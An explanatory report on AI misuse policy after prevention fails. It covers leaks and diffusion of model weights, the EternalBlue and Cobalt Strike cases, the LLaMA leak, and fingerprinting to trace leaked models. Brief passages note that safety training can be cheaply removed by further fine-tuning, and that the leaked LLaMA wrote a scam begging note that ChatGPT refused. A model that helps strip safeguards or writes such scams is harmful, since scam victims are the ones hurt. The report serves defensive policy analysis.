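# Shifting AI safety effort from containment to detection after prevention has failed

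## What it means for prevention to fail, and what can still be done

People who try to stop the misuse of artificial intelligence can work at two points. Prevention, also called containment, means keeping a model, a capability or a method from reaching those who would misuse it. Companies guard their models against thieves, restrict who may use them and withhold research that would serve as a recipe. Detection and response matter when somebody has the thing anyway. Detection is noticing that misuse is in preparation, under way or already done. Response is whatever follows, from patching software and taking down servers to prosecution, medical treatment and repair. (Security manuals also use "containment" for stopping a breach from spreading, which is a different job.)

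Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) noted in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that for fairly modest AI systems a large share of the effort goes into helping society cope, whereas for more advanced systems most of it goes into prevention, by changing the models themselves and controlling who gets them. That emphasis is sensible while a capability is confined to a few well-guarded sites. Once the model has leaked, a rival has built an equivalent, or the method has been published, spending more on guarding the original protects little, a problem that people in computer security and biology faced before those in AI. The money may then do more good if it goes into detecting and responding to misuse.

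### What a developer gives up with the weights

A language or image model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine what the model produces for a given input. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model and alter it. The developer of a closed model keeps the file on its own machines and lets customers send requests through an app or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model posts the file for download. Other arrangements fall in between, such as services that let customers retrain a model without holding a copy. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on which more than 100 experts advised, lists seven levels of access.

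The operator of a closed service can log requests, block dangerous ones, fix a flaw for every customer at once and close an abuser's account. The operator loses these controls over any copy of the model once the model file is published. GitHub and Hugging Face, two large sites that host software and models, can delete a model from their pages, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle for casual abusers. But deletion doesn't remove copies on private disks, which determined people will post again elsewhere. Small teams can also cheaply remove the model's safety training by training it further on harmful examples. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, describes a developer's options after release as "lost permanently".

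Stolen weights could be more dangerous than published ones. A company that plans to publish can filter dangerous material out of the training data, and Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added later. A company that never meant to publish may have had less reason to do this, because it was relying on its own monitoring, which would not cover a stolen copy.

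### Leaks, diffusion and publication

Prevention can fail because a particular file gets out, others develop the same capability independently, or somebody publishes the method. What is still worth protecting depends a good deal on which of these happened.

Meta's LLaMA language model leaked onto the open internet a week after the company began giving the weights to researchers on request. Theft is harder to document. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to stop the best-resourced attackers. After a model is leaked or stolen, the developer's next model, training data and engineers' know-how may all be intact and still worth guarding. It also matters who has the copy, because a foreign intelligence service has good reason to keep a stolen model to itself, while anyone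 can download a file from a public sharing network.

Diffusion, the spread of a capability as others copy it, rebuild it or become able to afford it, does not require a breach. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes several routes: engineers reconstruct a rival's advance from public information, researchers change employers, and companies train their own models on a stronger model's answers, which is usually called distillation. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. When the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a smaller one with 32 billion parameters, the copy scored 94% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97%. A far smaller copy scored 84% on the same test but got less than half of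 R1's score on a test of graduate-level science. Epoch AI concludes that distillation could bring a company very close to the broad abilities of a leading model with several times less computing. Most people planning a particular crime want only a narrow skill, and Epoch AI concludes that the reduction in computing can be much bigger in such cases.

Once others have rebuilt a capability, securing the original weights no longer contains it. The developer can still protect its lead by securing its next model and making it harder for rivals to collect its models' answers in bulk.

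Even less can be done to contain a method once it is published, because there is no file to track down and readers already know what it said. But a method is rarely enough by itself. The reader also needs skill, equipment and materials, and some of these come through a chokepoint, a step that misuse can't avoid and where someone can check for it. The standard example is buying synthetic DNA from a commercial supplier. It may also be worth withholding unpublished details, such as those a laboratory learns through long trial and error.

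All of these failures come in degrees. If ten governments hold a dangerous model, defenders face a few cautious adversaries with something to lose, but if ten million people hold it, some will be reckless and some will not care about getting caught. A takedown that cuts the number of holders from ten million to one million does not restore prevention, but it leaves defenders with fewer potential attackers. Preventing the next release can also be worthwhile even after a dangerous model is out. Bengio and colleagues point out that even when each release adds little to what is already available, a run of such small increases can add up to a large one.

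### Why a given capability keeps getting cheaper

AI capabilities spread faster because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives two examples. Training a program to classify the ImageNet collection of photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing to train in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of that. Costs fell partly because the computing that a dollar buys on the graphics chips used for AI has doubled roughly every two years. The rest of the fall came from better algorithms and training data, which let developers get the same result with less computing.

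Nobody knows precisely how fast software progress reduces the computing needed for a given capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold each year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, estimates 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025, compared with about three times in older work. The spread matters for planning. If a capability needs $100 million of computing today, the cost would fall to $1 million in two years at the tenfold rate, more than six and a half years at the twofold rate, and about fourteen months at the fiftyfold rate. Cheaper chips would shorten these times further.

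Running a model at a given level of ability also gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the price of running the newest models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because they are bigger and reason at greater length. So an attacker who can make do with last year's ability pays less over time, while a defender who insists on the best model available pays more.

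Pilz and colleagues call this widening circle of users the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which the same savings let the biggest spenders get more from their budgets. The leaders therefore tend to reach new capabilities, including dangerous ones, before others do. Specialised models can be exceptions. AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-3, and a small group might be able to afford a dangerous biological model on that scale as soon as someone thinks of it.

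When leading developers do reach a capability first, defenders get some warning. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During the buffer, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. The buffer can be short. Epoch AI put the average lag of the best open-weight models behind the best closed ones at four months for the first part of 2026. Toner sees two ways to lengthen it. Developers can delay wide release, or forecasters can identify a worrying capability sooner so that defenders can start preparing. She also allows that a new technique might suddenly improve models already in circulation, leaving hardly any buffer.

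Toner also distinguishes between two kinds of policy target. A fixed-capability target aims to deny people a given level of AI capability, such as enough to help a novice break into a power grid. A frontier target follows whatever is most advanced at the time. Rules about the frontier can focus on a few very large computing clusters year after year, while enforcing a fixed-capability target means watching more and more people with less and less equipment. For this reason, she thinks indefinite denial is the wrong goal for misuse.

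### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi and colleagues treat harm from AI as a chain. Someone develops a capability, it diffuses to users, one of them uses it harmfully, that use causes some initial harm, and wider damage follows. In their terms, capability-modifying interventions act on development or diffusion, for example by training a model to refuse certain requests or offering it only through a monitored service. Adaptation takes as given which capabilities exist and who has them, and acts later in the chain by avoiding harmful use, defending against the initial harm or remedying the damage.

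The running example is a criminal who uses a general-purpose model to write spear-phishing emails, messages tailored to fool a particular recipient, in the hope of getting into a company's files. Suppose the company makes weapons. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The firm keeps its employees' names and contact details out of easy reach, and the state makes punishment likely enough to deter. Defence applies if the emails go out anyway. The firm trains its staff to recognise them, installs software that flags suspicious messages, and lets only a few people open the most sensitive files, and then only with other employees' approval. Remedy applies if the criminal gets in and sells what he finds to a foreign government. If the firm has planted false documents on its servers, the buyer cannot be sure that what it bought is real. The firm's government can also give engineers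 reasons not to work for the buyer, since stolen plans are often hard to use without the unwritten knowledge behind them.

These measures don't depend on which model wrote the emails or how the criminal obtained it, which makes adaptation attractive once prevention has failed. However, Bernardi and colleagues offer them as illustrations and make no claim about how well they work.

All three kinds of measure depend on detection, so this scheme does not treat it as a separate stage. The police cannot deter people they never identify, a mail filter cannot block a phishing email it does not recognise, and a firm cannot start repairing the damage from a theft it does not know about. A developer monitoring its own service may see a customer ask for phishing emails. When a criminal runs a leaked model on his own computer, nobody else sees the request, and the first visible sign may be an email arriving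 at the target. After a leak, detection therefore has to move to mail servers, banks, laboratory suppliers and other places where misuse involves somebody else's system.

### Resilience, and how little anyone has tested it

Resilience is how well a society or system withstands harm and recovers from it, whatever tools the attacker has. Bengio and colleagues divide it into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting before the next one. Against cyberattacks, a company resists by requiring more than a password at login. It absorbs an attack by splitting its network so that staff can cut off the infected part while backup systems keep running. It recovers by restoring its data from offline copies, and it adapts by reporting the incident to a body that can share the lessons. These are all long-standing security practices. Bengio and colleagues rate incident response plans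 for cyberattacks as fairly mature and software for spotting AI-generated content as much less mature. They found little concrete evidence about how well most resilience measures work against harms that involve AI.

The sums are mostly small. The British government's seed grants for protecting societal systems come to at most £4 million, and a joint resilience fund from Microsoft and OpenAI holds $2 million. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes it will fund. By comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024.

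Adaptation has worked well in other areas. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* cites road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles grew, thanks to seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. Those changes took decades. A four-month buffer is too short for anything similar unless defenders have done the slow work beforehand, and that preparation can determine how much a release matters. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) includes this in its test for publishing weights, so the same model may be an acceptable risk for a well-prepared society but not for a less prepared one.

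### Five questions to ask of any failure

How much effort to move away from prevention, and where to move it, depends on the particular loss. Five questions reveal most of the differences between losses.

1. Can anyone recall the thing? A company can revoke access to a service in minutes. Nobody can revoke a downloaded file or a printed genetic sequence, though there are in-between cases, such as software that needs regular updates from its maker.

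2. How fast does it spread, and to whom? A few months with a handful of holders may be enough to fix the weakest systems. If thousands of people have a copy by the weekend, defenders have to work with whatever they had in place already.

3. Can anyone see the misuse? An intruder in a company's network leaves traces for those who keep logs. A person making illegal images on a home computer may leave none until he shares them.

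4. Can a response arrive in time? Spotting misuse is worth paying for only if somebody can then do something useful. A software fix may take days to write and months to reach every machine, and a vaccine takes longer than that.

5. Does any remaining prevention still buy time? A chokepoint may survive the loss, or the next model may still be secure. Even a leaky restriction can be worth its cost if it delays the least skilled attackers while defenders prepare, and if defenders actually use the delay.

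## Leaked hacking tools: EternalBlue and Cobalt Strike

Attack software leaked and spread years before anyone worried about leaked AI models, and two cases have run long enough to compare. EternalBlue was a program that the US National Security Agency (NSA) used to break into Windows computers through a flaw unknown to Microsoft. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Cobalt Strike is a commercial product that companies buy to test their own defences, and criminals have long used pirated copies of it. Nobody could recall either tool, but Microsoft could repair the flaw that EternalBlue relied on. Cobalt Strike does not depend on any particular flaw, so its owner and the police had to go after the servers that criminals ran it from.

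### How the NSA lost EternalBlue

According to Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers leak, NSA reported critical flaw to Microsoft*, which draws on reporting by The Washington Post, the NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years. Early versions crashed so many target computers that staff called it "EternalBlueScreen", and the agency's hackers needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft, but the agency kept it to itself. One employee said that if a target had noticed the tool and turned it on the United States, the entire Department of Defense would have been vulnerable.

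In *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools Released by the Shadow Brokers*, Schneier inferred from the documents' timestamps and the tools' limited support for Windows 8 that the theft took place in 2012 or 2013. The first public sign of it came in August 2016, when the Shadow Brokers posted a different set of NSA tools, aimed at equipment from makers such as Cisco and Fortinet. According to Fortune's *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative's 'Mistake'* (2016), investigators' main theory was that an NSA operative had carelessly left this set on a remote computer about three years earlier and that Russian hackers had found it there.

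The operative owned up soon afterwards, but the NSA did not tell the manufacturers. It tuned its sensors to detect anyone else using the tools, saw no foreign spies or criminals using them against American or allied targets, and concluded that it had no duty to give an immediate warning. EternalBlue may have leaked by another route, but the episode still shows how detection can fail when it isn't paired with a repair. The sensors could not detect a thief who was saving the tools for later, and meanwhile the manufacturers had no chance to fix their products.

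A former senior official told the Post that after the August publication, the Obama administration decided the NSA would alert the affected companies, because the tools had lost much of their intelligence value. On 7 January 2017 the Shadow Brokers offered a set of Windows tools for sale. Bonderud (2017) reported that the government's computer emergency team advised users to update Windows and check its file-sharing component, though nobody had hard evidence that the group possessed what it was selling. Updating could not help much yet because Microsoft had no fix for the flaw. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw, early in 2017 by Schneier's account. Microsoft cancelled its regular February patches for the first time and released the fix on 14 March.

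| Date | Event | Days from the fix | Days from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 January 2017 | Shadow Brokers offer Windows tools for sale | 66 before | 97 before |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases the fix | 0 | 31 before |
| 14 April 2017 | Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 after | 0 |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry spreads | 59 after | 28 after |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya spreads | 105 after | 74 after |

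Defenders had the fix for a month before EternalBlue was free to download, and for almost another month before the first big attack. On the day the tools were published, Microsoft told customers it had already patched most of the leaked exploits (Fortune, 2017). The problem was the patch gap, the time between the release of a fix and when users install it.

### Two months was not long enough

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files and demands payment, and it used EternalBlue to spread by itself between computers. MPR News' *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack* (2017) reports that it locked more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries. Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is 'Directly Responsible'* (2017) quotes Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser, who wrote that it "cost billions". Paying did not unlock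 the files, and once this became known, victims stopped paying.

The most careful record of the damage comes from the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament. Its *Investigation* (2017) found that WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services in England. It locked 34 of them out of their devices. The other 46 were disrupted without reporting an infection, often because they had shut down their systems while waiting for national advice. WannaCry also infected 603 other NHS organisations, nearly all of them GP practices. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,494. At least 139 patients lost an urgent appointment for suspected cancer, and five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient. The NHS had not worked out the total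 cost when the report was published.

NHS Digital, which ran the national computer systems, had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to install the fix. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which the fix covered. A minority ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting. About 5% of the NHS's equipment still used XP, including scanners that only the manufacturer could update. The Department of Health had no formal way to find out whether trusts had acted on the alerts, and NHS Digital could not order them to do anything. NHS Digital had inspected the security of 88 trusts before the attack, and all of them had failed.

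On the day of the attack, NHS England finally required organisations to confirm by midnight that they had installed the fix or dealt with the infection. By the evening of 14 May, 44% of GP practices had the necessary patches. Some presumably had them already, so we can't tell from this figure how much the deadline achieved. It does suggest that checking who had followed the March alert would have taken little effort and had a good chance of working.

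The emergency response was muddled. The department had a plan but had never tested it locally, and national bodies took until 6:45 in the evening to settle who was in charge. Many trusts had lost their email, so staff used WhatsApp on their own phones. A security researcher stopped WannaCry from locking more computers by finding a kill-switch, a built-in means of turning the program off, and activating it that evening. At a White House briefing in December, Bossert admitted that the United States had been lucky as well as prepared, and warned that it was not going to "get so lucky" next time.

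Bossert attributed America's lighter losses mostly to better defences. Officials also worked fast. By mid-afternoon they had every major internet provider on the phone or in the operations room, and by nine at night they had more than 30 companies on calls. Timing may have helped too. NHS England thinks the worst-affected English regions suffered more because WannaCry reached them early in the day, before the researcher found the kill switch.

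NotPetya spread on 27 June, according to the security firm mnemonic (2017), about six weeks after WannaCry. It surpassed WannaCry, which a Fortinet strategist had called "probably" the peak for the leaked tools a few days after that attack. NotPetya reached about 200,000 computers and cost the shipping company Maersk roughly $300 million, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2018). The security company ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, as reported in Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The White House put the total damage in the billions of dollars and called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history.

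More diligent patching would not have prevented all of this. *No, the U.S. Government Should Not Disclose All Vulnerabilities in Its Possession* (Ledgett, 2017) attributes most of NotPetya's damage to stolen login details. Ledgett was deputy director of the NSA until April 2017, so he had an interest in playing down the agency's tool. But if he is right, a company could have patched most of its computers and still suffered badly.

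Many computers remained vulnerable to EternalBlue even after two global attacks. In about two weeks to 12 July 2017, a researcher's free scanner, which administrators could run on their own networks, found more than 50,000 vulnerable computers (Paganini, 2017, *Eternal Blues scanner allowed to find 50,000 EternalBlue-vulnerable host*). That was about one in nine of the machines checked, according to Bonderud (2017). People who choose to run a scanner aren't a representative sample, so the true share could be higher or lower. One administrator found only two vulnerable computers out of 10,000, though even two could have let an attacker in.

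Attackers kept using EternalBlue for years. ESET's detections of it fell to a few hundred a day after WannaCry, then climbed from September 2017 and passed the previous year's peaks in April 2018, according to SecurityWeek. Trend Micro's *Putting the Eternal in EternalBlue* reports that the company was still detecting WannaCry more often than all other ransomware families combined in the first half of 2019. Detections include attempts that security software blocked, so they overstate the harm, but they show that some infected machines were still trying to spread WannaCry two years after the fix. Five years on, the SANS Internet Storm Center estimated that thousands of systems on the internet still had the flaw.

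### Cobalt Strike and the hunt for servers

Cobalt Strike lets a company's security testers act like intruders who have already broken in, to see whether its staff notice. Cybersecurity Dive reports that criminals and state hackers use cracked copies to send commands to computers inside a victim's network and keep their access, often as a step towards installing ransomware. These copies, which have had their licence controls removed, are usually older versions, according to SecurityWeek's *Cobalt Strike Abuse Dropped 80% in Two Years*.

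A patch protects a computer by removing the flaw that an attack needs. Attackers use Cobalt Strike after they have broken in, by whatever means, so Microsoft had no single flaw to remove. Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, keeps adding protection against cracking to new versions, but this doesn't affect the old copies that criminals already have.

The weak point of a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike is that it needs a server to send the criminal's commands to the victim's network and receive the results. The server needs an internet address, and the criminal usually rents the machine from a hosting company. Servers that run the same software tend to respond in similar ways, so investigators can search the internet for that pattern and compare the matches with traces from known attacks. Once they have checked that a server doesn't belong to a legitimate tester, they ask the hosting company to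 switch it off. If the criminal uses a web domain, they can have its traffic redirected to a harmless machine, a technique called sinkholing, which cuts him off from the computers he has infected.

Fortra began doing this on a large scale in 2023 with Microsoft and Health-ISAC, through which health organisations share warnings about cyberattacks. That spring, a US federal court authorised them to disrupt the servers. Microsoft's crime unit had previously targeted the control servers of one malware family at a time. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) calls the new campaign larger and more complex because it aimed to remove a tool that many groups used. SC Media reports that the partners worked with internet providers and national computer emergency teams. Microsoft warned at the outset that they would have to be persistent.

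Police forces joined the effort through Operation Morpheus, a three-year investigation led by Britain's National Crime Agency that ended in a coordinated takedown in July 2024. Investigators flagged 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and 593 of them, or 86%, were taken down, according to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*. But these addresses belong to rented machines, and criminals who lose one can rent another.

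In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike seen in the wild had fallen by 80% in two years. Fortra and its partners had also seized more than 200 domains. Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* puts the average time from detecting a server to taking it down at under a week in the United States and under two weeks worldwide. (Fortra calls this "dwell time", a term that more often means how long an intruder goes unnoticed.) The company credits automation for much of the speed of these takedowns.

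All of these results come from Fortra, which sells the product and has an interest in the campaign looking successful. The news reports repeat its 80% figure without an independent count. The figure covers only observed copies of one tool, so a criminal who hid his server better or switched tools would look the same as one who gave up. Bob Erdman of Fortra told ITPro that the company had expected criminals to change their methods, for instance by moving to more distant hosts or less popular tools, and that this had "proven to be true". The most important number is how much crime simply moved, since an 80% fall in observed copies of Cobalt Strike could accompany a much smaller fall in ransomware attacks. The campaign probably still hindered criminals, who had to abandon a mature tool and keep replacing servers, but it is hard to say how much.

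### Repair and pursuit

Once a computer's owner installs the March 2017 fix, EternalBlue no longer works on that machine, however many people have a copy. But millions of owners each have to act, including hospitals with old scanners and no spare staff. With Cobalt Strike, a few skilled organisations do nearly all the work of finding and shutting down criminals' servers, and a hospital that has never heard of the tool is safer when its attacker's server is shut down. The cracked copies survive every takedown, though, so criminals could put their servers back if Fortra and the police stopped looking.

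Speed matters for both repair and pursuit. Repair needs to happen before the first large attack, which came 28 days after EternalBlue was published. AI tools that write exploits could shorten that interval. Pursuit has no single deadline, so taking a server offline after six days still limits the damage by preventing its use from then on.

Some prevention also remained worthwhile in both cases. In May 2017 the Shadow Brokers claimed to hold 75% of the NSA's arsenal and offered a monthly subscription to further leaks. The claim may have been a boast, but the NSA knew which tools it might have lost and could warn the makers of the products those tools targeted before the next leak. Similarly, Fortra's work on new versions of Cobalt Strike leaves criminals with older copies that defenders know well.

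A leaked AI model resembles Cobalt Strike more than EternalBlue, because it has many uses and no single patch would make it harmless. But efforts to stop criminals from using Cobalt Strike relied on their needing a server that others could find, and a model running on a private computer doesn't need such a server.

### Should the NSA have told Microsoft sooner?

Repair worked as well as it did because the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw before the Shadow Brokers made it public. Critics think this gives the agency far too much credit. In Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, the company's president, Brad Smith, blamed governments for stockpiling software flaws and compared the theft of the NSA's tools to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. He wanted an international agreement requiring governments to report flaws to software makers.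 On this view, a 31-day head start does little to make up for the NSA's conduct. The agency had left every Windows user exposed for five years to a flaw that its own staff thought could expose the whole Department of Defense, and then failed to keep it secret.

Officials replied that the blame belonged to the attackers, and to a lesser extent to people who had not updated their computers. Bossert said the NSA was not to blame at all, though he conceded that the government needed to protect its tools better. He said the government reports almost 90% of the flaws it finds and keeps the rest. Ledgett said the NSA had historically reported over 90%. He called full disclosure "unilateral disarmament" because the agency uses such flaws to protect troops and disrupt terrorist plots, and other countries would not disclose theirs. He also thought the people behind WannaCry and NotPetya would have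 found other flaws to use.

Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, also argued in the White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing* that the government can't see which flaws its adversaries have discovered, so the flaws it reports are unlikely to be the ones those adversaries are using. Reporting flaws would then deprive the NSA of sources of intelligence while closing few of the holes that attackers exploit.

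Some of this defence is weaker than it sounds. Disclosing nine-tenths of flaws doesn't help much when a single one from the retained tenth can do billions of dollars of damage. emptywheel's *Rick Ledgett's Straw Malware* (2017), a post on a national security blog, objected that most critics had never asked the government to disclose everything. It also disputed Ledgett's statement that WannaCry exploited Windows XP. The National Audit Office's findings support this objection, at least for the NHS, where most infected devices ran Windows 7. This matters because a victim running software that Microsoft no longer supported would bear more of the blame than one who was two months late with an update.

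Joyce's argument may well hold for a flaw that is still secret, but it fails once somebody steals the tool. The agency then knows which flaw an adversary has, and reporting it is sure to get that flaw fixed. So even someone who accepts keeping some flaws secret should want the NSA to report a flaw as soon as it suspects a theft. If Microsoft had issued its fix in the autumn of 2016, soon after the first leak, users would have had more than half a year to install it before WannaCry, instead of 59 days. Judging by how long EternalBlue stayed in use, some users would still not have installed the fix in time, but there would have been fewer of them.

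Fortune's *The Wannacry Cyber Attack Puts NSA Hacking Back Into Focus* (2017) reported that Ari Schwartz, who had handled these questions at the National Security Council under Obama, thought governments could no longer expect to keep flaws secret for very long. In November 2017 the White House published its rules for deciding which flaws to report and promised to regularly review any it kept secret. In January 2020 the NSA reported another serious Windows flaw to Microsoft, this time within weeks of finding it. Fox Business' *National Security Agency tips off Microsoft to major security flaw* reported that the security firm Recorded Future thought the 2017 changes were the likely reason.

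## Leaked model weights: LLaMA and what a developer can do afterwards

People who downloaded Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 could run it on their own computers, so Meta had no flaw to patch and no criminals' servers to track down. It could ask websites to remove copies and try to show that someone else's model was derived from LLaMA, but Meta could not learn from either step what people were doing with the model at home.

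### How LLaMA got out

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Academics, industry laboratories and people in government or civil society could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. The licence prohibited commercial use. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, LLaMA matched or beat much larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, in tests.

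On Friday 3 March somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Copies then spread by torrent, where people downloading a file also share pieces of it with each other, so there is no central server to switch off. One person proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's own GitHub page. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described the leak as the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson said some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the policy of sharing models with researchers.

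That policy made a leak likely. Every approved researcher received the whole file, so one careless or defiant recipient could leak it, and Meta had no way to take it back. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg that June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley said Meta should have known that the model would spread, and asked how many researchers it had approved and what it had done to track misuse (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023).

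Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had tried to balance openness against control and ended up in "the worst place of all". Most of the public still had no proper access, while anyone malicious who looked for the model could get it.

### Six weeks of building

The most convenient timeline of what followed comes from a leaked internal memo by a Google researcher, which the newsletter SemiAnalysis published as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). The researcher wanted to persuade Google that it could not outcompete freely shared models, and the newsletter's editors disagreed with him. Not every date is reliable either. The memo dates the release of Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA, to 19 March, but links to an announcement dated 30 March.

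On 12 March, nine days after the leak, a programmer got LLaMA running on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, but it was too slow to be useful. Six days later, another programmer had it running at a practical speed on a MacBook without a separate graphics chip, by storing each weight in only four bits.

The original LLaMA continued whatever text it received and was poor at following instructions. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, trained it to follow them for less than $600. The Stanford team started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, then paid OpenAI less than $500 to use one of its models to produce 52,000 more. They trained the smallest LLaMA on these for three hours, for under $100. In a small blind test judged by five of the student developers, Alpaca won 90 comparisons with that OpenAI model and lost 89.

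Alpaca might well have appeared without the leak, since Stanford's researchers don't say that they used the leaked copy and, as academics, could have obtained LLaMA from Meta. The leak mattered more afterwards, because Stanford published its recipe on 13 March and anyone with the file could follow it. Another developer's version took only hours to run on a single high-end gaming card. By early April a Berkeley team had built Koala, another chatbot, for about $100. In more than half of comparisons with ChatGPT, people preferred Koala or had no preference.

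Stanford also ran a public demo of Alpaca, with a content filter and a watermark on the output. The team acknowledged that people who trained their own copies could avoid both. It soon closed the demo, citing the cost and the filter's inadequacies. Meta could no longer withdraw LLaMA in this way because the weights had leaked.

There is little evidence of how much harm any of this did. The senators noted that LLaMA would write a note begging for money while posing as someone's son, which ChatGPT refused to do. But the only use by the public that they could cite was people automating their Tinder profiles and conversations. A model of LLaMA's quality may not have helped criminals much, but nobody was in a position to see whether it had.

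In any case, recalling LLaMA would have achieved much only for a short time. On 28 March, 25 days after the leak, the chip company Cerebras released language models that it had trained from scratch. According to the Google memo, outside developers then no longer depended on LLaMA.

### Takedown notices

Within about a week of the leak, Meta began asking websites to remove LLaMA. Vice reported that one GitHub repository was already offline and that the head of Hugging Face was warning users not to upload the weights. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub a formal copyright notice about llama-dl, a project that helped people download the model. Other users had made hundreds of copies of the project, and Meta alleged that most of these copies also infringed its rights, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories.

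The letter covered many repositories, but it arrived 17 days after the leak, when LLaMA already ran on laptops, and it did nothing to the torrents. Takedowns are less effective against leaked weights than against Cobalt Strike, because someone who wants a model has to find a working link only once. A criminal using Cobalt Strike needs his server to stay reachable for as long as he uses it, so each takedown interrupts him.

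Copyright may also be a weak basis for these notices. GitHub warns complainants that copyright generally doesn't cover facts, including data. A model's weights are numbers that software has calculated, largely from other people's writing, and a court might treat them as data. Under GitHub's rules, a user can also file a counter-notice, and the site then restores the material within 10 to 14 days unless the complainant goes to court.

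Takedown notices still take little enough effort to be worth sending, partly because companies learn from them that using the model would be a legal risk. A developer should send them on the first day, when each link removed may prevent many downloads, and put little effort into them after the first few weeks.

### Proving that one model comes from another

A leaked model often reappears under another name. In January 2024 a model called "miqu" turned up on 4chan and performed so well that users suspected it came from the French company Mistral. According to The Decoder, it beat every model except GPT-4 on one test. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, VentureBeat reported, and said the copy carried a watermark. He also said Mistral had built the model from Meta's Llama 2.

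Outsiders could check that last statement. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed a test of whether two models share an origin, and it confirmed that miqu descends from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2. Such methods go by the name of model fingerprinting. This one looks for something that a developer inherits with somebody else's weights and has no reason to change, the order in which the model's internal units happen to sit. It works like this:

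1. Take the same layer from both models. Its weights form a table in which each row belongs to one hidden unit, a small component that responds to some pattern in the input.

2. Compare every row in the first table with every row in the second and score how similar they are.

3. Pair off the rows, one to one, so that the total similarity is as high as possible.

4. Check whether the pairs sit in the same places, with row 1 matching row 1, row 2 matching row 2, and so on. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation, r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)), where h is the number of rows and d is how many places apart the two rows in a pair are. If every row matches its counterpart, r is 1. If the matches are random, r is close to 0.

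5. Convert r into a p-value, the probability of getting at least that much agreement if the two models had separate origins.

The test works because the order of the hidden units doesn't affect what a model does. Training starts from random numbers, so two developers who start separately end up with units in unrelated orders, even if they use the same data. A developer who starts from a leaked model keeps its order, which further training barely changes. Layers have thousands of units, so even slight agreement is strong evidence of a shared origin. With 10,000 rows, an r of 0.1 would occur by chance less than once in a billion billion comparisons.

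Zhu and colleagues tried this test on all 210 pairs of 21 published models with the same design. The models were related in 69 pairs, and the test identified all 69. One of the models was Llemma, whose developers had trained it on additional text equal to more than a third of the amount originally used to train Llama 2.

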